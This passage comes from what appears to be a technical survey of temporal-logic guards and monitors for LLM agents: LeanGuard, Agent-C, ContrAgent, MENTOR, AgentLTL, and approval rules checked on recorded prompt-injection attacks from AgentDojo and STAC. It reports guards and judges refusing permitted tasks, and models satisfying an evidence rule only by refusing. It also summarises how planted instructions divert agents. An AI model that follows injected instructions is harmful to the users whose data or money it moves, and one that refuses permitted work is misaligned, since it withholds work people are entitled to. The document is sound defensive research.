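Researchers applied past-time rules to learning agents before applying them to LLM agents. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (AAAI 2024), the source of the water-tank example, uses them in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Each action has a past-time formula as its precondition. At every step, the software evaluates these formulas on the history so far and hides ("masks") the actions whose formulas are false. The learner chooses among the remaining actions, so it can't break a rule even while exploring.

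Masking suits an agent with a short, fixed list of actions, such as opening or closing a valve. An LLM agent writes its calls as text, with order numbers, amounts and messages as arguments, so it has no such list. Systems for LLM agents therefore check a call after the model proposes it, or intervene while the model is writing it. They also have to get their atoms from databases, tool results and conversations, whereas the tank's water level is simply a number.

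### A guard with a proof

*LEANGUARD* presents a system of the same name that checks each proposed call before it reaches the tool. Its rules use Previous, Once and Since. The rule-writer can limit each operator to a time window and to events that concern the same person, conversation or resource. For example, one rule allows a sensitive action only if there was a confirmation within the last ten minutes.

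A LeanGuard policy combines permits that allow a class of calls, requirements that add conditions, and forbids that block calls. A call goes ahead only if at least one permit holds, every applicable requirement holds, no forbid applies, and the evaluation finishes without an error. The last condition matters for rules that contain "not". Suppose the agent may cancel an order that has not shipped, and the order's status is missing from the database. LeanGuard reports an error and blocks the call, whereas a program that treats "shipped" as false would find "not shipped" true and allow the cancellation.

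Both the rules and the evaluator are written in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs of theorems. The rules get their meaning from *LeanLTL* (2025), the temporal logic library mentioned earlier. *LeanLTL* lists past-time operators as future work, so LeanGuard reverses the history and translates each past-time operator into its future-time counterpart. According to the main theorem, the evaluator returns "true" exactly when the reversed history satisfies the translated formula, for every formula and every history. Another theorem extends this result to the whole decision to allow a call.

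A proof like this rules out programming errors such as the wrong recurrence for weak Since in the 2002 paper by Havelund and Roşu. It doesn't show that the rules express what the company wants, that the database facts are correct, or that the customer really agreed. In the experiments, a separate LLM call simulated the confirmation screen, and a later audit found that it had generated some confirmations incorrectly.

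### What LeanGuard stopped and what it cost

The main experiment used τ²-bench and five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model attempted 278 customer service tasks under three conditions: with no guard, with a guard that reported only that a blocked call had not run, and with a guard that also reported which rule was broken and gave a hint. The guard's policies contain 45 rules for 43 tools. An LLM drafted them from the benchmark's written policies, and people reviewed and corrected the drafts.

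| | No guard | Guard, bare denial | Guard with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that ran and changed the database | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs in which an LLM judge found a violation | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Task success | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The zeros are guaranteed, because the same rules decide which calls may run and which count as forbidden. The 33 forbidden calls in the unguarded runs are more informative. They occurred in 28 of the 1,390 runs (2%), and 17 of the calls broke a temporal rule. The true number of forbidden calls is probably higher, since the researchers couldn't check consent afterward. The count also leaves out calls that changed nothing, such as looking up an order before authenticating the customer.

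In the two guarded conditions, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, but not all of them would have caused harm. Nearly a third (551) were invalid calls, mostly by telecom agents trying to use tools on the customer's own phone, and another 72 were faults in the connecting software. Temporal failures accounted for 411 calls (24%), most of them made before the agent had authenticated the customer or read the record. However, 164 of the 411 broke only two rules that are stricter than the benchmark's own policy. Excluding those calls leaves 247, or 15% of all stopped calls.

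Task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% with feedback, which could be due to chance (p = 0.21), and to 68.9% with a bare denial, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). With feedback, success fell by 7.9 percentage points in retail but rose slightly in the other two domains. Retail success also fell, from 86.9% to 75.0%, in a repeat on 100 tasks with one model and four runs per task. The limit of one modification per order may have contributed to the retail losses, because it is one of the two stricter rules and applies only in retail.

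Feedback made agents somewhat better at recovering from denials. They repeated the same call 30% of the time after a bare denial, compared with 22% after feedback. The share of denied actions that they later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%.

LeanGuard can also search for a small change to the arguments that would make a call acceptable, and prove that the policy allows the result. In a replay of 1,613 denied calls, 252 had been denied because of wrong arguments, and LeanGuard found such a change for 88 of them, usually within milliseconds. Changing the arguments can't fix a call that requires an earlier event that never happened. Of the denied calls, 298 needed an earlier step such as authentication, and 185 needed the customer's approval.

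The second benchmark, DTap, tests agents against attackers who either instruct the agent directly or plant instructions in content that it reads. LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. But success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the experiment gave agents permission to read but not to write, so bookings, trades and emails failed no matter who requested them. In the medical domain, LeanGuard blocked patient registration, which accounts for about half of the lost tasks (992 of 1,918).

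In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely need writes, the agent still completed 75% of them, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The DTap figures therefore measure the effect of a read-only permission more than that of temporal logic. A deployment that allowed approved writes would probably lose fewer harmless tasks and stop fewer attacks, but we can't tell how many from this experiment. LeanGuard also checks only tool calls, not what the agent writes to the customer.

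### Checking a call while the model writes it

An LLM writes a call one token, or short piece of text, at a time, choosing each token from a probability distribution. Agent-C, a system by Kamath and colleagues, checks whether adding the partly written call to the trace would break a rule. If so, the model goes back and chooses different tokens. This method needs the model's full probabilities, which commercial providers don't reveal, so for their models Agent-C requests a new call instead.

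Agent-C's rule language includes Before, After, "for all" and "there exists". A Before rule names a later call, an earlier call and the conditions that connect them. The conditions can refer to arguments, to the results of earlier calls and to the current state of the tools. Agent-C translates the rules into first-order logic and passes them to a constraint solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of conditions. The customer service rule described earlier has this past-time form:

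Always, for every order x: if *look_up*(x) then Once (*identify* returned the owner of x)

The printed rules don't match the written policies exactly. One policy lets customers identify themselves by email address or by name and postcode, but the rule mentions only email, so by itself it would block customers who gave their name and postcode. Another policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Its formula checks only that the payment method's name contains "gift_card", so it doesn't establish that the customer has such a card. Further rules, or the tools themselves, could cover both cases.

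On τ-bench, Agent-C raised conformance to the policies from 77.4% to 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% with GPT-5. As with LeanGuard, the design guarantees 100% conformance to the formal rules. Utility also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% with GPT-5. Kamath and colleagues count a task toward utility only if the agent completes it and complies with the policy. An unguarded agent that skips authentication and then finishes the task gets no credit, so preventing the violation can raise utility even if the number of finished tasks stays the same.

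The gain was larger with Qwen3-32B, whose utility on the retail tasks rose from 25.5% to 53.3%. Its utility fell to 9.6% with DynaGuard, which uses another LLM to judge the agent's output.

### Future-time formulas on a growing record

ContrAgent, the system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, uses rules written in future-time logic on finite traces, but it also checks calls before they run. It blocks a call only if no continuation of the run could then satisfy the formula. Each formula can in principle be converted to a finite automaton, but ContrAgent instead stores the part of the formula that the rest of the run must still satisfy and rewrites it after each event.

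For example, the rule that no refund may happen before a policy check is written (not *refund*) weak-Until *check*. An event that is neither a refund nor a check leaves the formula unchanged. After a check it becomes "true", and after a refund without a check it becomes "false". The computation needed for each update does not depend on the length of the run. The method never wrongly reports a permanent violation, but it can report one late because an unsatisfiable formula doesn't always simplify to "false" immediately.

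Each ContrAgent rule is a contract with two parts. The assumption describes what the agent's surroundings must provide, such as valid authorisation data, and the guarantee describes what the agent must then do. If the assumption fails, ContrAgent attributes the failure to the surroundings, not to the agent. The atoms can compare arguments with text patterns or stored values and can read counters. A limit of two transfers can therefore be written as Globally (*number of transfers* ≤ 2), without the nesting that a plain past-time formula needs.

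The live test used SOPBench, a set of customer service tasks that a written procedure either permits or forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 40 tasks in each of seven domains.

| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second LLM judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
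| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The other methods were safe largely because they also refused permitted tasks. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompted agent blocked only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. Completion of permitted tasks under ContrAgent fell from 90% to 68%, since a guard doesn't make the model more capable.

The same contracts did worse on recorded runs. They flagged about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs by 23 models, and only 55% of the 95 unsafe runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper attributes the misses to requirements that the contracts don't cover, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with the 98% in the live test of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

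ContrAgent also scored recorded τ²-bench runs against 37 policy rules. In retail, Claude 3.7 reached the right final state in all four attempts at 59.6% of the tasks, but no task had four attempts without a rule violation. Almost all of this gap came from the rule against combining text with a tool call, a formatting rule that also dominated the AgentPex results. With that rule excluded, 59% of the tasks had four successful and compliant attempts.

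### A formula that differs from its English

One of ContrAgent's example rules is that the agent must get a new confirmation before it sends anything after reading untrusted content. The printed formula is:

((not *send*) Until *confirm*) or Globally (not *send*)

As noted in the section on final states, this formula accepts a run in which the reading comes after the confirmation. It is also too strict because it has no atom for reading, so it requires a confirmation before the first message even if the agent has read nothing from outside.

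The past-time rule for confirmation after untrusted content avoids both errors. With one event per step, it has a shorter equivalent:

Always (if *send* then not ((not *confirm*) Since *untrusted*))

In words, whenever the agent sends something, no earlier reading of untrusted content is still waiting for a confirmation. These are the verdicts on five short runs:

| Run | Verdict in English | Printed formula | Past-time formula |
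|---|---|---|---|
| *send* | pass | fail | pass |
| *untrusted*, *send* | fail | fail | fail |
| *untrusted*, *confirm*, *send* | pass | pass | pass |
| *confirm*, *untrusted*, *send* | fail | pass | fail |
| *untrusted*, *confirm*, *untrusted*, *send* | fail | pass | fail |

The mistake isn't a limitation of future-time logic, which can express the rule just as briefly:

Globally (if *untrusted* then ((not *send*) weak-Until *confirm*))

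The printed formula has the same structure as the paper's refund rule, with *send* in place of *refund* and *confirm* in place of *check*. This structure works only when one event unlocks an action and no later event can lock it again.

The paper links this rule to its results on prompt injection, but it describes a different check for that experiment. ContrAgent blocks a call if its target came from a tool's output, unless the user named the target or the task legitimately involves it. This check doesn't require confirmation, so the error in the printed formula may not have affected the results. On recorded runs of 22 models, the check reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. Contracts that the system learned from attacks reduced it to 1.7%, but they were tested on those same attacks, so this result is weak evidence of how well they would block new ones.

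### Duties that the agent must finish

A guard can't force an agent to do something by blocking its calls. To address this, MENTOR, the system by Anand and colleagues that translates written manuals into formulas, recommends calls that make progress and refuses the call that ends the session while a duty remains open. This encourages the agent to finish but doesn't guarantee it. On one benchmark, MENTOR let the agent stop after 25 calls even if it hadn't finished, and an agent could keep making useless calls until then.

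MENTOR's language is future-time logic plus Once, which can apply only to single atoms. The rule that the agent must check the distance before booking is written as Globally (if *book* then Once *check*), with a separate copy for each route. A constraint solver handles conditions on arguments, such as the travel class, and can suggest a value that the rules allow.

Before any run, MENTOR turns the formulas into a game in which the agent chooses a call and the environment chooses the result. A call is unsafe if it breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable. At the start of the travel example, the distance check makes progress and both booking calls are unsafe. Ending the session is also unsafe because nothing is booked yet.

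MENTOR can give its advice as text, for instance by replying to a blocked booking with the exact distance check to make first. If it has access to the model's probabilities, it can also rule out tokens that lead only to unsafe calls and make tokens for useful calls more likely. The text version worked best with stronger models. Llama 3.1, a small model that often did not follow the text, gained more from the changed probabilities. On one set of office tasks, the share it completed correctly in all five runs rose from 6% to 38%.

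Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on 191 tasks from their own benchmark, MANTRA, which checks finished runs against automatically generated constraints. The table shows the share of tasks that each of two commercial models completed correctly in all five runs, using the text version.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | GPT-5.4 mini with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | Claude Haiku 4.5 with MENTOR |
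|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail (from τ²-bench) | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline (from τ²-bench) | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The standard errors are 5 to 8 percentage points, so several of the smaller gains, including Haiku's three points in retail, could be due to chance.

The results also depend heavily on the atoms. MENTOR uses an LLM to turn the task description and free-text tool results into labels. In the Sneaky Sasquatch domain, a Qwen3 agent with GPT-4.1 as the labeller completed 80% of the tasks correctly on all three attempts. With any of five open-weight models as the labeller, it completed at most 7%. Without MENTOR, the same agent completed 33% correctly on all five attempts, which is a harder test. A correct formula with badly labelled atoms was therefore far worse than no guard. Anand and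 colleagues also trained a small open-weight model to imitate GPT-4.1's labels, and with that model as the labeller the score was 68%. In the retail domain, the choice of labeller made little difference.

### Scores, retries and training

*AgentLTL* uses first-order future-time logic, so a formula can contain variables for values in the trace, such as the files that the agent has read. The program substitutes each value in turn. Every rule has a weight, and a run receives a compliance score between 0 and 1:

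score = 1 − (weight of the violated rules) / (weight of all the rules)

Partial credit makes sense for measuring progress, but it can hide a serious violation. If ten rules have equal weight and the agent breaks only the one against unapproved deletions, it scores 0.9.

The benchmark has twelve artificial procedures with arithmetic tools, each at five levels of difficulty. The rules for each task come from one reference run. Each of seven models performed 360 runs per setting. Rules about the overall order of calls were the hardest for every model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of its runs but passed only 15% of the checks on overall order. Some of these failures may be harmless, because a different order can also be correct, as with Mohammadi's ninth rule.

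Before each call, AgentLTL can check the rules that can be permanently violated before a run ends, and it checks the others at the end. The researchers tested two responses to a violation, neither of which is a strict guard. Under "block-and-warn", the first attempt fails with a warning, but the call goes through if the agent repeats it exactly. This raised the average scores of five models and lowered those of two. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained the most, from 0.60 to 0.87. "Soft-block" ends the run after three violations of the same rule. In the results table, it had the lowest score for three of the seven models (the paper's text gives four), because agents lost the chance to recover.

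The score can also serve as a reward in training. On two procedures left out of training, a 4-billion-parameter model improved its accuracy from 8% to 46% and its compliance score from 0.63 to 0.80. The compliance score made up half of the reward. The rest depended on getting the right answer and staying close to the reference run, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of temporal rules.

A separate experiment illustrates vacuous truth. Models answered questions about where functions are defined in 16 code repositories, and a rule required every name in the answer to have appeared in some tool result. In past-time form:

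Always, for every name x: if *answer_mentions*(x) then Once *tool_returned*(x)

When the prompt told Gemma-4-31B to rely only on retrieved evidence, the share of answers that satisfied the rule rose from about 2% to 13%. Most of the increase came from refusals, which satisfy the rule because they mention no names. Only 3% of all answers were both correct and supported by the tool results.

### Comparing the systems

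| System | Temporal operators | Treatment of data | When it checks | Selected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | Previous, Once and Since, with time windows | arguments and database facts; events grouped by person, conversation or resource | before each call | τ²-bench success 72.7% without the guard, 70.9% with feedback |
| Agent-C | Before, After | arguments, tool results and tool state, through a solver | while the model writes the call, or once it is complete | τ-bench utility of Claude Sonnet 4.5 up from 71.8% to 75.2% |
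| AgentLTL | future-time | variables for values in the trace | before each call or after the run | block-and-warn raised compliance for 5 of 7 models |
| ContrAgent | future-time | text patterns, stored values and counters | before each call or after the run | SOPBench forbidden tasks blocked up from 32% to 98% |
| MENTOR | future-time, plus Once | a copy of the rules for each item; a solver for arguments | before each call, and optionally while the model writes it | MANTRA operations tasks with GPT-5.4 mini up from 62% to 77% |

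All five systems can express the rule that an agent must identify a customer before opening an account. LeanGuard would use Once, Agent-C would use Before, and AgentLTL and ContrAgent would forbid opening the account until the customer is identified. MENTOR accepts either this last form or a formula with Once. The verdicts would be identical for this rule, so the choice of operator can't explain why the reported results are better for one system than another.

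The systems' results are not comparable. LeanGuard ran all 114 retail tasks of τ²-bench with a simulated customer, MENTOR ran 57 adapted ones, and ContrAgent only scored recorded runs. Agent-C used the older τ-bench. ContrAgent and MENTOR share another benchmark, which one paper calls SOPBench and the other AgentOrca, but they report different measures. ContrAgent reports averages for a Gemini model and counts permitted and forbidden tasks separately. MENTOR reports results for four other models and requires success in all five runs.

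A fair test of the operators would keep the tasks, the model and the atoms fixed and change only the rule language. Anand and colleagues ran a similar comparison, using the same LLM procedure to write rules for MENTOR and for AgentSpec, an earlier language for agent rules. On the operations tasks, a Qwen3 agent succeeded in all five runs on 58% of the tasks with MENTOR and 19% with AgentSpec. But MENTOR also gave the agent the next call to make, while agents under AgentSpec often got stuck after a refusal, so this advice may account for much of the difference.

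## What a recorded trajectory must contain

Even a correct formula gives wrong verdicts if the record leaves out approvals, or if a program labels the wrong events as approvals. Kekatos and colleagues measured this effect by checking approval rules on agent runs that other researchers had published.

### Five rules on recorded attacks

Each of the five rules introduced earlier requires an approval before one class of risky action, such as deletions or payments. A program turned every recorded run into labelled events. It sorted tools into the five classes by keywords in their names, such as "delete" or "transfer", and recognised approvals by words such as "confirm" or "approve". No agent ran during the study, so the results show which recorded calls break a rule but not how an agent would react to being blocked.

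Most of the runs came from two benchmarks. STAC contains 483 attacks, each a chain of tool calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful step. AgentDojo tests whether instructions planted in an agent's data, such as an email, can divert it from the user's task. Kekatos and colleagues used 6,899 AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o and set aside 96 of them because they contained no usable tool calls.

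| Runs | Runs that broke at least one rule |
|---|---|
| STAC attacks (at the harmful last step) | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

The STAC result comes from MonPoly. DejaVu and a formally verified version of MonPoly flagged the same 347 chains. This agreement is good evidence that the programs evaluated the formula correctly, but all three used the same labels, so it isn't evidence that the labels were right.

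Kekatos and colleagues attribute the 136 missed chains to last steps outside the five classes, such as calendar changes. That can't explain all of them, because the run with the confirm_for_deletion call, described in the section on approval rules, also passed, and it ends in a deletion.

The rate of 29.3% on harmless runs is too high for a gate, and Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the rules only to select runs for human review. The rate also varies widely between AgentDojo's four simulated workplaces:

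| Workplace | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In banking, the rules caught nearly every attack, but they also flagged four out of five harmless runs, because a banking agent's normal work is to make payments.

In 52% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the last harmful call, with a median lead of one call. These figures may overstate how much warning the rules give, because the rules fire on any risky action and some of the early violations could come from the user's own task.

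### Why the rules found no approvals

None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an explicit approval, so the formula Once *approve* is false at every step. On these runs, the rule Always (if *risky* then Once *approve*) therefore reduces to Never *risky*. Every run that passes does so vacuously, because it has no risky step, and a list of forbidden tools would give the same verdicts.

The approvals are missing from AgentDojo because the user sends one message with the task and the agent then works alone until it finishes. The agent cannot propose an action and wait for an answer, and none of the 68 tools is for requesting approval. STAC's users send more messages, but in its attacks the agent carries out the harmful step without going back to the user. A search of the messages for phrases that grant permission, rather than for tool names, found such phrases in 39 STAC chains, but they came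 before the harmful step in only 3.

For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues ran the same search on 1,980 recorded trajectories from τ-bench, whose policies require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing anything.

| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages per run (mean) | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with permission before the changing or harmful call | 0 of 6,899 | 3 of 483 | 1,039 of 1,980 |

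τ-bench's recorded conversations contain these confirmations, although its comparison of final databases doesn't use them. All 1,039 confirmations follow an agent message with no tool call, which suggests that the customers were answering a proposal. About 89% of the trajectories contain a call that changes something, and permission came first in roughly 59% of those. The other 41% aren't necessarily violations, because a search for set phrases misses some ways of saying yes. The search could also count a "yes" that referred to a different action.

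τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so Kekatos and colleagues couldn't measure detection on it. They would like to see a benchmark that combines its conversations with AgentDojo's attack labels. Simply adding an approval field to AgentDojo's logs wouldn't help, since the field would stay empty until the benchmark included a user who could answer.

### Using data that the record does contain

Some rules can check other facts instead of approvals. For example, a banking agent might read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money in two AgentDojo runs. In the first, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the agent pays the supplier, who also appears in the past transactions. In the second, an email tells the agent to "pay the March difference", and the agent pays an account that appears only in that email. Both runs contain the same three calls, and the general payment rule flags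 both.

A rule with the payee as an argument distinguishes them:

Always, for every payee p: if *transfer*(p) then Once *known_payee*(p)

The atom *known_payee*(p) is true when the account data lists p as an earlier sender or recipient. These are the results for the payment rule alone, on the banking runs:

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment needs approval | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
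| The payee must be known | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |

Switching from the general rule to the payee rule avoids five false alarms in 25 harmless runs but misses about nine more attacks in every hundred. The payee rule's false-alarm rate of 24.0% is uncertain because there were so few harmless runs (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 43.4%). In a larger set of 700 harmless banking runs by many models, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. It could not have added any, because it can fire only where the general rule does, so the tiny p-value that Kekatos and colleagues report for this difference is less informative than the trade-off between attacks and false alarms. The general rule flagged successful attacks 1.8 times as often as harmless runs, and the payee rule flagged them 2.9 times as often.

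A similar rule, which requires an email's recipient to be in the user's contacts, gave a smaller improvement. It flagged 5 of 46 harmless office runs instead of 7, but detection fell from 42.5% to 39.2%.

The payee rule still flags the first payment to a new supplier, even when the user wants it. To allow such payments, the rule would need the condition "Once *known_payee*(p) or Once *approve*(p)", which again requires a record of approvals.

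### Twelve fields for each event

Kekatos and colleagues propose that agent benchmarks record twelve fields for every event. The table matches each field with a rule that needs it, and most of these rules come from earlier sections.

| Field | A rule that needs it |
|---|---|
| timestamp | The approval is at most 24 hours old. |
| actor | The approval came from the owner, not from the agent. |
| tool | The agent calls the identification tool before the account tool. |
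| action | Every deletion needs approval, whichever tool performs it. |
| object | The approval covers this particular file. |
| recipient | The agent pays only known payees. |
| source | The agent gets a new confirmation after reading outside content. |
| approval_id | Each approval covers one deletion, even if several approvals are open at once. |
| session_id | Approvals lapse at the end of a session. |
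| state_before | The file is still the version that the owner approved. |
| state_after | A backup exists after every step. |
| trust_domain | A confirmation counts only if it comes from a trusted system. |

Current attack benchmarks record the tool and the action, and in some runs the object and the recipient. They do not record timestamps, approval and session identifiers, the two states or the trust domain, although the software that runs the agent has this information at every tool call.

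Logs from deployed agents can be better in this respect. Anthropic documents a log event for decisions about tool permissions. It contains a timestamp, a sequence number, the name of the tool, the decision (accept or reject) and its source (the user, a configuration file or a hook). The sequence number is a useful addition to the twelve fields because it preserves the order of events. But the attributes specific to this event don't include the file, so on their own they could support a rule about deletions in general, not one about a particular file.

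*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to record the evidence behind agents' actions, also lists timestamps, the actor's identity, the trustworthiness of sources and the scope of a permission as things to record. The twelve fields can link a deletion to an approval, but none is specifically for recording what the approval covers, such as one file or the whole folder.

Restarts can also create gaps in the record. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), agent frameworks often don't record which external effects have already taken place. Suppose an agent makes a payment, crashes, and resumes from a copy of its state saved before the payment. If the record also returns to that point, the formula Once *pay* becomes false again, and a rule that allows only one payment permits a second.

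Records can also be falsified, so the facts that a formula uses must come from trusted sources.

### How long a wrong label lasts

A wrong label affects different operators for different lengths of time. If a program mistakes a harmless message for an approval, Previous *approve* is wrong for one step. The formula (not *revoke*) Since *approve* can stay wrong until the next revocation, and Once *approve* can stay wrong until the end of the run, though a real approval would make both correct. A missed approval does less damage, because the next approval the program recognises makes both the Since and Once formulas true.

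The risk of a false report grows with the length of the run. If a program wrongly reports an approval at 1% of steps, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report is about 10% after 10 steps and 63% after 100. These figures are only a rough guide, because real errors tend to recur when the same wording does and so are not independent.

Kekatos and colleagues found such an error in their own labels. Their list of approval words included "ack", for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "slack", so the tools invite_user_to_slack and remove_user_from_slack counted as approvals. The runs contained 595 such calls. After each call, Once *approve* stayed true for the rest of the run, so none of the rules could fire. Correcting the list raised detection in the Slack workplace from 40.3% to 63.9%.

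They also found an error in the labels for risky actions. The tool get_most_recent_transactions only reads data, but it counted as a payment because its name contains "transaction". One mislabeled call can make Always (rule) false for the rest of the run. Fixing this type of error reduced false alarms on harmless runs from 32.5% to 29.3%.

Even the corrected keywords put only 47 of 54 hand-checked tools in exactly the right class. When Kekatos and colleagues used the hand-checked classes for those tools without changing the formulas, the detection rate on AgentDojo rose from 70.1% to 79.9% and the false alarm rate from 29.3% to 43.9%.

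### Atoms that need judgement

No keyword in a tool's name can show whether a document contains personal data. Suppose an agent must not send anything outside the company after reading such a document:

Always (if *send_outside* then Never *personal*)

If the labelling program wrongly reports personal data in a restaurant menu, anything the agent sends outside for the rest of the run breaks the rule. If it misses the personal data in a patient's file, the agent can send the contents to anyone without breaking the rule until the program detects personal data in another document.

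Many harms depend on what a text means. R-Judge, the third benchmark in the replay study, contains 301 unsafe and 270 safe agent records. The five approval rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe cases involved privacy leaks, false information or bad advice, which the order of tool calls doesn't reveal.

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, propose using a language model to decide which atoms are true and a temporal formula to check their order. Their labelling function can use the whole conversation so far, which it needs because "yes, go ahead" is an approval only in response to a particular question. In their experiments, small models that only supplied the labels matched or exceeded leading models that judged the whole rule. When models had to reason about order themselves, their accuracy fell as the events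 moved further apart and as the number of rules and atoms grew. Their formulas are in future-time logic, but past-time formulas could use the same labels.

The labels don't have to be perfect. In *Lean4Agent* (2026), a paper on a system for verifying agent workflows, people checked 1,460 conditions that a language model had written for 12 workflows. They found 36 errors (2.5%), all of which made a condition too weak, and correcting them changed no verification results. However, these conditions described the design of a workflow, whereas in a long recorded run, one wrong label can affect every later step.

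Another option is to keep the uncertainty in the formula. In *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, Herd, Kelly and Stolle (2026) replace true and false with degrees of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which the temporal operators combine over time. So far, they have illustrated the method only on a simple example, and a gate using it would still need a limit on how much uncertainty is acceptable before it allows a call.

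### Rule checks compared with a language-model judge

If a rule needs no judgement, an ordinary program may check it better than a language model. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu et al., 2026) tested this on its benchmark of 300 agent tasks. In 86 of the tasks, the agent must not take certain actions unless a stated condition holds. For example, it must not close a support ticket while the problem is unresolved. A program checks these rules against the agent's tool calls and the simulated services' own logs. A single violation reduces the task's score to zero.

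Ye and colleagues then gave the job to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash. It received the full conversation, including every tool call, and the grading program's source code. On more than 2,000 runs by five models, it missed 12 of the 27 safety violations the program had found (44%). Across all 14 models in the study, it missed 37 of 96 (39%).

This judge saw the whole series of calls, although the paper describes such a judge as "trajectory-opaque". When Ye and colleagues added the services' complete logs, the judge missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms on 50 clean runs, up from none. It had the rule and the relevant events but didn't apply the rule reliably, so missing evidence doesn't explain the result.

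Two people reviewed the 12 violations without knowing which method had flagged each one, and settled any disagreements. They agreed with the program every time. The missed cases included irreversible actions the agent took before getting confirmation, the kind of violation that past-time rules describe.

This comparison favours the program in one respect, because the program found all 27 violations. A judge might have noticed others that no rule covered, which the 44% wouldn't reflect. Better instructions might also help the judge. In Mohammadi's study of support-desk runs, a judge told to check every step flagged all 200 faults that left the agent's final reply unchanged, although each of those scripted runs contained only one fault.

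Language models did better on questions that need judgement, such as the quality of a text. On 300 such grading items, their scores matched human graders' scores 95% of the time. Ye and colleagues therefore use a program when they can write the criterion as a rule, and a language model otherwise.

### Several agents without a common order

With several agents, even correct labels may not be enough, because the order of events on different machines can be unclear. Suppose one agent, the TestRunner, tests a change to a program, and another, the Committer, decides whether to merge it. The Committer may merge the change only if the tests have passed and haven't failed since. One log reads:

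1. The TestRunner records a pass and reports it.
2. The Committer receives the report.
3. The TestRunner finds a failure in a further test and reports it.
4. The Committer merges the change.
5. The Committer receives the second report.

On this list, (not *failed*) Since *passed* is false at step 4, so the merge is a violation. But the Committer could not have known about the failure. The order of steps 3 and 4 is also uncertain, because a slow clock could put the merge first in the log, and the same run would then pass the check.

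Causal Past Logic, which Bollig defines in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, relies on only two facts about order. Each agent's events have a definite order, and an agent must send a message before another can receive it. An earlier event is visible from a later one if a chain of these orderings connects them. Steps 1 and 2 are visible from the merge at step 4, but step 3 is not.

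The logic adds an operator to Previous and Since. @A(φ) means that φ was true at the latest visible event of agent A, and it is false if no event of A is visible. Previous and Since follow the events of one agent at a time. The Committer's rule becomes:

if *merge* then @TestRunner((not *failed*) Since *passed*)

At step 4, the TestRunner's latest visible event is the pass at step 1, so the rule allows the merge. In Bollig's fuller version, the TestRunner's result must also be for the version of the code that the Committer is about to merge. Otherwise, a pass for an old version would allow a new one to be merged.

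This verdict is about the Committer's decision, and the merged code is still faulty. To reduce the risk of merging faulty code, the Committer could first ask the TestRunner for its current status and wait for the reply. A new failure could still occur after the reply, unless the TestRunner stops testing until the merge is complete.

Where Since appears in the formula also matters. Suppose the TestRunner passes the change, then fails it, then starts another test. The report of the failure is delayed, but a later message arrives. The failure is now visible, because it came before that message on the TestRunner's side. The formula above is false, as it should be. With Since outside the @ operator, the formula would follow the Committer's own events instead:

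(@TestRunner(not *failed*)) Since (@TestRunner(*passed*))

At each of the Committer's events, the latest visible status was either "passed" or "testing", so this version is true and allows the merge. In a small trial, Bollig asked a coding agent three times to write a rule like this from an English description. In one attempt, the agent put Since in the wrong place and corrected it after its own tests failed.

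To evaluate these formulas during a run, each agent counts the events it knows of for every agent and stores the latest truth values for each. It attaches this information to its messages, and the recipient keeps whichever entries are newer. Bollig proved that the result always matches the definition, and checked the main proof in Lean. For a code review with four agents, the monitor took less than 0.1 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. With 32 agents and a different formula, it added 17 kilobytes to each message.

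Checking such a rule after the run requires a log that shows which receipt belongs to which message. None of the twelve fields records this, so a benchmark with several agents would also need an identifier for each message.
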